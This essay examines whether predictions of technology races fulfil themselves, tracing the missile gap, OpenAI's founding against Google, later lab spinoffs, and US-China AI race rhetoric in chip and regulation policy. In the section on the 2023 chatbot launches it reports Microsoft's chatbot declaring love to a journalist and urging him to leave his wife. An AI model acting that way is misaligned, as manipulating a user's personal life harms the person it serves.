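| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 (launchers) | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Belfield and Ruhl, following the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, write that the September 1961 estimate counted only four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The declassified text gives 10–25 launchers. Stoertz noted that this was still somewhat high and that analysts later reduced it, so four may be close to the truth, even though the September estimate doesn't give that figure. According to Weapons and Warfare, Khrushchev later called his first ICBMs "only a symbolic counterthreat".

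American analysts knew their evidence was weak. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent called the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers. The analysts gave them anyway because defence planners needed them. They also reasoned that failing to find missiles did not prove there were none. This was sensible when they could see so little of the country, but it meant that only a near-complete search could prove them wrong. Satellites made such a search possible. The first fully successful satellite mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined.

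### Who gained from the higher figures

The Air Force produced the highest forecasts and stood to gain most from them. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-published study, that the armed services expected the estimates to affect their shares of the defence budget. Opposition politicians could use the gap against President Eisenhower. According to Military Wiki, John F. Kennedy was speaking of a "missile gap" by August 1958, as he prepared for re-election to the Senate. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones.

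The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe in the gap. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin, and his boasts helped him look strong until the Americans could check them. But exaggerating the Soviet lead also gave the Americans a reason to build faster.

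Every agency's forecast was too high, most likely for reasons they shared: Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's claims and the shock of Sputnik. Self-interest explains less of the error than it seems to. The CIA had no missiles to buy and still forecast 150. The Army and Navy gave lower forecasts, which also suited them, because they were competing with the Air Force for money. Self-interest better explains why the Air Force was so slow to change its mind. In September 1961, with the satellite evidence in hand, its intelligence chief still believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

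The United States meanwhile began or sped up funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after Sputnik, and it deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959. Bird and Bird conclude that there was a gap in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. The United States kept building after learning the truth, as it had with the atomic bomb, and by 1967 it had more than a thousand ICBMs.

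### Did the American build-up cause the Soviet one?

Soviet forces did grow. A later American estimate published by the Office of the Historian gives 205–235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964 and 250–350 for mid-1965. The force that analysts had forecast for 1961 therefore arrived about three years late, after the United States had built missiles to counter it. If the American missiles caused the Soviet ones, the missile gap was a self-fulfilling prediction.

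There is a good case that American predictions did not cause the Soviet missile buildup. The September 1961 estimate attributes the small Soviet force at the time to a choice made in about 1958. The first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders built only a few and hurried to develop a better one. The analysts believed that Moscow had always wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. If they were right, the Soviet Union would have built a large force whatever Americans predicted.

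Another common explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the Soviet Union had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, made it resolve never to be so weak again. The crisis probably explains more of the growth in the late 1960s than of the growth up to 1964. A year before the crisis, American analysts had already forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 and thought the Soviet Union could then add 100 to 150 a year. That implies 175 to 275 by mid-1964, a range that includes the later estimate.

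The Cuban missile crisis was also partly connected to the missile gap. In 1961 the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not reach the United States from Soviet soil. Moving some to Cuba was a quick way to make up for its lack of ICBMs. The American lead made that lack more worrying, so the American build-up may have contributed to the crisis that people now cite as an independent cause.

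The September 1961 estimate also gives some support to the idea that the American build-up mattered. It predicted that Soviet plans up to 1966 would depend partly on American missile sites, and said there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet made a definite decision. However, these were guesses about Soviet intentions by American agencies that had just been wrong about the number of missiles by a factor of at least five. To settle the matter, historians would need Soviet records showing why the leadership chose the numbers it did.

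The missile gap therefore only partly passes the four-step test. Secret estimates show that American officials believed in the gap, and they acted, although Sputnik alone might have led them to build many of the same missiles. Some kind of missile race was already coming, but its size and speed were probably not yet settled. The false forecasts may well have increased both, though nobody has shown by how much.

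### How far the lessons reach

Belfield and Ruhl conclude that governments should gather better intelligence and be sceptical of alarms, though they accept that some sprints are justified. They also think AI is especially prone to false alarms, citing the AI expert Missy Cummings's argument that a country could easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be unachievable.

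Their evidence is two cases that they chose because the alarm was false. American experts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. They thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, but the first test came in 1949. Houghton finds that the Americans had assumed they had plenty of time and had let their atomic intelligence organisation fall apart after the war. More scepticism about Soviet progress would have made that error worse, while better intelligence would have helped in all three cases.

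The political scientist Jack Snyder has a more general explanation for false alarms. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that some groups have privileged access to information and a narrow interest in competitive policies, and so exaggerate foreign threats. They think the technology industry's lobbying about China resembles this. The Air Force of 1960 fits the description well. But Snyder developed the argument to explain why great powers overexpand, rather than to explain technology races, and the CIA's own forecast shows that people with no such interest can be badly wrong too.

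Nathan Sears (2023) studied ten issues that people have presented as threats to all of humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to AI and biodiversity loss. Where governments failed to respond adequately, he found that the great powers had put national survival ahead of shared restraint. After 1945, for instance, atomic scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, but the great powers were more afraid of losing an arms race.

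It is hard to tell from such cases whether talk of national survival caused the damage. Governments that already distrust each other are likely both to talk this way and to refuse restraint, so the talk may be only a symptom of that distrust. Sears's cases also include at least partial successes, among them the ozone hole and biological weapons. Repairing the ozone layer did not require any country to give up a military advantage, so it is a poor guide to what might have worked for the atomic bomb. Biological weapons are a closer precedent, though the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after signing the 1972 treaty banning them.

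## AI companies founded because others were expected to build AGI first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" because he expected Google to build advanced AI first. The result was OpenAI, which released ChatGPT seven years later. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, OpenAI announced its founding publicly, so its rivals knew about it and reacted.

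### The emails of 2015

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, later sued the company, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists them by date. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". By the end of June they had agreed on a laboratory of seven to ten people that would try to create the first general AI.

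Altman argued that nobody can stop AI, that Google will probably build it first, and that somebody else would do it better. His argument also depends on the unstated premise that one more laboratory won't speed up AI or make it less safe by enough to cancel the benefit. He gave no reason for thinking that AI can't be stopped. In the same email he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation", although a government strong enough to regulate AI laboratories could presumably also slow them down. In June he proposed delaying a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

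The founders gave similar reasons at the trial in 2026. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to Daily Sabah's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom large over Musk-OpenAI trial* (2026). He also said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. This is only Musk's side of the conversation. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to Ortutay's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict didn't settle whose history was right. The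 emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before their dispute began.

Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI, because Google seemed so far ahead that trying looked hopeless (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The belief that Google was winning gave him his reason to compete and also nearly put him off. A prediction that a rival will win should discourage new entrants unless it leaves them some chance of changing the result.

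### Keeping up with Google

Once OpenAI existed, its founders constantly compared it with Google. They had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

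Google's AI laboratory DeepMind apparently took OpenAI seriously. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind would make everyone there "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also highlights this episode. Altman's information was hearsay, but OpenAI acted on it, raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. A bidding war had already begun. A list of salaries that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk two months later included a Facebook researcher on $800,000 a year.

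In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. He thought the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". The American analysts who believed in the missile gap had also preferred to overestimate their rival. A laboratory that follows Musk's rule will sometimes hurry when it has plenty of time, and may never learn that it didn't need to.

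OpenAI also planned its hardware around competing with Google. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, estimated that one Google laboratory had around 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for training AI. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and eventually "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018 Musk concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month. In December 2018 he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could raise money from investors and offer them a capped profit.

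In January 2018, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. So the belief that AGI was near did bring in money, but much more easily when it came with a share of the proceeds. It is unclear from the emails whether the investors were afraid of Google or just wanted a return.

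Brockman did not want a race. Before the launch, he hoped OpenAI could be "a neutral group" that talked about humanity winning rather than any one company winning. In 2018 he still wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In its charter, published that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and help any careful project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. This promise constrained OpenAI only if its founders were willing to consider a rival careful, and they had started the company because they didn't trust the leading rival.

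Some people close to the project doubted that it was helping. In January 2016 an outsider, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as AGI got closer, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, argued that if OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and run it at a larger scale. Sutskever had reported in 2017 that DeepMind was already using one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump.

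### Leaving OpenAI to compete with it

In September 2017, as the founders argued over who would run a for-profit OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create "an AGI dictatorship". They then used this argument for an alternative to Google against Musk, saying that his terms would let him become a dictator himself. Over the next seven years, people from OpenAI started at least three more companies to build advanced AI.

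Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons, none of which requires a race: AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, its effects might begin within a decade, and they were not confident it would go well. Anthropic makes the race argument most clearly in its guidance for its Claude models. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to "developers less focused on safety". Altman made the same argument about Google in 2015.

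Anthropic gave investors a more commercial version of this prediction. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This implied that investors who could fund a competitor in the race would miss their chance if they waited. Anthropic may well have believed the prediction, but it would have been useful to tell investors either way.

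Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems (*Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*). When he introduced xAI in July, he said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. That explanation is harder to reconcile with his testimony three years later, when he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, and then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). With the jury out of the room, the judge observed that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company in exactly the same field.

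Sutskever also left OpenAI, and in 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose launch statement promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company is weak evidence that predictions of a race are self-fulfilling, because that promise doesn't mention rivals or a race. It does show that investors needed little more than the promise. They valued the company at $30 billion by March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal headline cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

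### How critics read the foundings

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives AI development a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It thinks such talk mainly serves to keep investment flowing, and that people who warn of extinction have helped the industry as much as anyone. This may be right about the effect, but it is a poor account of what OpenAI's founders thought. Sam Altman told Elon Musk in a private email that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Musk already agreed with him about the danger, and there was no company to promote until months later.

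Criticism of Anthropic is more specific. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak complains that the company's core views omit both the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who will all face strong pressure to accelerate, and the effect of Anthropic's actions on other laboratories. The second omission is the more serious one, because the effect on other laboratories is the premise that Altman left out. A reader commenting on *Anthropic core views on AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum asks what releasing Claude to the public could achieve apart from "increasing arms race dynamics". Another post on that forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

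Giving an impression is different from making a promise, and people remember such conversations differently. Still, the charge is consistent with the reasoning behind the bet. A safety-focused laboratory has to be near the frontier to have any influence there, and the frontier moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a company could sincerely plan to stay close behind and still end up in front.

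### The winter of 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not turned it into a general product. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because a mistake would hurt its reputation more. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

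On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. "The race starts today," said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

Both products showed signs of haste. Google's promotional material for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Microsoft's chatbot declared its love to a New York Times journalist and urged him to leave his wife, and Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, at first kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude once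 the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

These months are the best evidence that founding OpenAI sped up its rivals. Google and Anthropic had both chosen not to release their chatbots, then released them after ChatGPT came out. This closely resembles the assurance game, but they were responding to a product with millions of users. Google would have worried about its search business even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Nadella's remark was worded as a prediction of a race, but he was announcing one he had just started, against a company whose advertising revenue he wanted.

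Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because they expected Google to build AGI first. OpenAI needed funding on Google's scale, so it took money from Microsoft, and it later released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google's leaders. There is good evidence for each of these steps, but it is less clear whether a similar race would have started without them.

### Would the companies have raced anyway?

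Before OpenAI was founded, DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010, Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook had a large AI laboratory. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its competitors all depend on, and anyone could have used it. Karpathy argued in 2018 that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s and that progress came mostly from more computing power and data. If so, the technology did not depend much on who founded which laboratory.

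Money would have attracted competitors too. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that they had let their decisions be driven by the thought of a financial return within two or three years. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as were Anthropic and Musk's firm. OpenAI's founding as a non-profit passes the third step of the four-step test, because profit alone does not explain it. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. The companies that came later are harder to judge, because by then it was clear how much a leading AI laboratory might be worth.

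Altman made two predictions in the same email. One was that Google would probably build AGI first. If OpenAI or one of its offshoots gets there instead, that prediction will have defeated itself, as the founders wanted. The other was that somebody would build AGI whatever anyone did, and the founders may have helped to fulfil it. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent. If so, there was one strong favourite in 2015 and hardly a race. That matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes less care when a rival is close behind.

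Belief in the race seems to have created particular competitors and probably made the public contest start earlier, though nobody has shown by how much. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept LaMDA to itself for another year or several, but large technology companies would probably still have raced each other at some point.

### The careful entrant

The founders can concede that they sped up the race and still argue that the outcome is better with them in it.

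Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google alone would have had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with AGI. A more careful company enters, wins half the time, and has a 10% chance of causing one when it wins. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies cut corners and adds ten percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 25%, higher than with Google alone. The entrant lowers the overall risk only if competition adds less than five points to each company's. A careful company might also reduce the risk without winning, by publishing safety research or showing governments what rules are practical, and competition could then add more than five points before the entrant made things worse. The founders wrote plenty in their emails about how much worse Google would be, but very little about how Google would react to a new competitor.

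Any founder can also use this defence. Altman thought OpenAI would be safer than Google, Anthropic's founders thought they would be safer than developers less focused on safety, and Musk thought he could do better than the company he had helped to found. Some of them may be right, but founders' confidence in their own good intentions is weak evidence of which companies are safer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, told the court that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and this belief keeps the struggle going.

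Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about the race narrative in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since observed in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the actual AGI race is mainly among American companies. This weakens the claim that someone will build AGI anyway. A founder can't make competitors stop, but the US government could order most of them to slow down at the same time. The usual reply is that China would then build AGI instead.

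## How the race with China entered American policy

Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Over the next eight years, companies and officials used the race to argue for limits on chip exports, more military spending on AI and lighter regulation. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration was also using it to defend selling advanced chips to China.

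The main study of this history is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how the technology industry used the idea of a race, and find that it served a wide agenda of export controls, military partnerships and reduced regulation. Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley promoted the idea of a race to Washington isn't independent support for the paper, because Liu wrote it, Hashim is Transformer's editor, and it draws heavily on the paper. Rendall and colleagues were still citing the paper as unpublished in October 2026.

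Tracing statements, money and careers can show who argued for a policy and whether the government then adopted it, but not what the government would have done if nobody had mentioned a race. It is also weak evidence of whether advocates were sincere, and Liu accepts that some who warned about China had legitimate concerns.

### What China planned in 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan set targets for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also aimed for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in 2030.

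None of the plan's three targets is a deadline for AGI, and many of its reasons for developing AI are domestic. It presented AI as a way to upgrade Chinese industry, help with an ageing population and give the government early warning of threats to social stability. It also called for using AI to strengthen national defence, and for "civil-military integration", in which civilian and military researchers share their results. The plan acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and promised laws and ethical rules for AI.

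The plan is still a kind of race prediction. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were already making it a national strategy, so China had to seize the initiative. Chinese officials were using foreign plans to justify their own, and Americans would soon use this one in the same way.

Some American readers were fairly calm about the plan. Paul Triolo, one of its translators, and Jimmy Goodrich wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. On their reading, the state was joining a boom that companies had started. By contrast, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the coming contest to the space race and suggested it might matter more, Transformer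 reports.

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that the Chinese government blamed a lack of high-end chips for part of its lag in AI. It also predicted that machine learning would become a flashpoint in the competition between the United States and China over semiconductors. More than four years later, the United States restricted chip sales to slow Chinese AI.

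### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report summarised in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). This claim went well beyond anything in the plan. Transformer adds that Altman wanted billions of dollars in government money so that OpenAI could keep pace. The intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

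That is one official's judgement of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed what he said. But OpenAI badly needed money at the time. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever was asking for more than eight times as many GPUs as the company had.

The pitch seems to have failed, since OpenAI went on to raise billions from investors. This prediction stops at the second step of the four-step test because its audience didn't believe it. American analysts in the late 1950s couldn't check how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so they planned for the worst. In 2017, the agencies looked for the Chinese project, didn't find it, and apparently concluded, sensibly, that it didn't exist.

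### The commission of 2021

Warnings about China had more success at the Pentagon. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited Chinese ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, many of the commission's members came from the industry, which stood to gain from at least the spending and the closer ties.

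The government did some of this. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what a fivefold increase would have reached. Two companies that had lobbied for the money also won contracts. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and his company received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought their software anyway, so the contracts are weak evidence that the warnings worked.

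Export controls were the recommendation that affected China most. They also had support from people who did not sell chips or software.

### The decision to restrict chips

The United States began by restricting particular Chinese companies, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and limited the whole country's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. A government that controls the supply can therefore influence who trains such models.

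In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Triolo traces the policy to two ideas. AI safety researchers had developed "compute governance", the proposal to control dangerous AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Foreign policy specialists had become interested in "choke points", places in a supply chain where one country can cut off another. Triolo argues that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about people misusing AI became a worry that China in particular might misuse it, and might reach AGI first.

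Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech in autumn 2022. His slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection for a small number of critical technologies. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the aim as staying several generations ahead of China in advanced technology, especially chips and AI.

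Transformer, citing a WIRED report, names three other people who helped bring about the controls. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at the 2021 commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both became technology advisers at the White House. All three had ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that was early to focus on China and AI.

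It is harder to tell which of these officials thought AGI was near when they drew up the controls. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the policy, but it doesn't quote Matheny, Chhabra or Buchanan on when they expected AGI to arrive. It describes three beliefs that became popular in Washington: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. It also reports that key members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, which was the month after the controls.

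The administration's public justification was also mainly military. According to Triolo, officials pointed to China's merging of civilian and military research and to the chips' possible use in supercomputers that model weapons. Fear of a Chinese AGI therefore probably explains the later tightening better than it explains the original decision. Later rules covered more chips, more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies. In January 2025 the administration published a framework that limited chip exports to countries around the world, partly to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. Such a wide rule is hard to justify by concern about weapons laboratories alone, and makes more sense if the government wants to limit how much computing power any Chinese company can use.

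The best evidence that officials believed in the race comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before Biden left office. It reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they "basically" said that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first. Axios gave this as the reason for the export controls.

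These private remarks are useful for the second step of the four-step test, but they are anonymous and paraphrased. The officials also made them more than two years after the first controls, when the AGI race had become a common explanation for those controls. Minutes or memos from summer 2022 would be much better evidence of what officials were thinking when they made the decision.

Sullivan was less single-minded in public. Asked in January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he chose the speed and scale of AI's advance over the easy answers of China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He told Axios that Trump should try to work with Chinese leader Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished on its podcast, he called competition with China a "chronic condition"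 that no grand bargain could cure, and recommended competing hard with enough guardrails to prevent a conflict.

The Biden administration cooperated with China on AI risk and also used chip controls to try to slow China's AI development. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was worth having, but it did not limit how fast either country could build AI.

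### The race as a reason not to regulate

Companies also used the rivalry to argue against regulation at home. In 2018 the Senate called Mark Zuckerberg to testify about privacy after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data from millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies and said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind them. Competition with China was a more useful subject for him than privacy. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

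The argument was more prominent in the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings. The campaign may have helped defeat the bill, but his stated reasons don't show that fear of China was decisive.

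Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model called R1 the same day, so R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation. But it gave David Sacks, the new White House adviser on AI, a good justification afterwards. He cited R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Democrats were alarmed too. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", a comparison with the satellite launch that had set off the missile gap.

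In March 2025 OpenAI sent the administration its suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China when arguing for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in China's 2017 plan.

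Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that anyone could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That is an exaggeration. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban didn't become law.

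*Mutually Assured Deregulation* challenges the claim that dropping safety rules would help the United States win. Its main evidence is that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a few months gained by skipping safety work would add very little security. Someone who believed in a decisive strategic advantage could reply that a few months matter most when the lead is narrow. That reply works only if AGI is close and the first country to build it can pull away quickly. A company that uses the race to oppose a law on facial recognition or copyright would also need to explain how that law affects who reaches AGI first.

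The people who invoked the race didn't agree on what it required. The table gives some of their demands, as Transformer reports them.

| Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports to China |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | Looser limits on chip exports |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
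| American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the race with China, Anthropic to argue for tighter chip export controls and Nvidia to argue for looser ones. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips. Either company could still be right about what is best for the United States. But if the race can be used to justify both policies, a government that believes in it still has nearly all its decisions to make, and companies have a strong incentive to influence them.

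### Selling chips in order to win

Under Biden, officials who worried about AGI saw China's access to chips as a danger. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, data centres and models, and under that definition exporting chips can help the United States win.

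The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race" and set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, as noted in *The digital race*, an interview from the Chinese business school CKGSB. The plan recommended removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon.

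Chip policy changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for stock it could no longer sell. In May the administration withdrew Biden's worldwide framework. That month it also banned Huawei's Ascend AI chips globally and signed large chip deals with Middle Eastern allies, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In December Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

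Sacks argued for such sales on the grounds that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, they have less reason to develop their own, and the United States remains the supplier. But Chinese companies can also use those chips to train better models. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be very unlikely to accept that trade-off. By the end of 2025, American officials were talking about a race as much as ever, but their decisions on chips were no longer consistent with a race to AGI.

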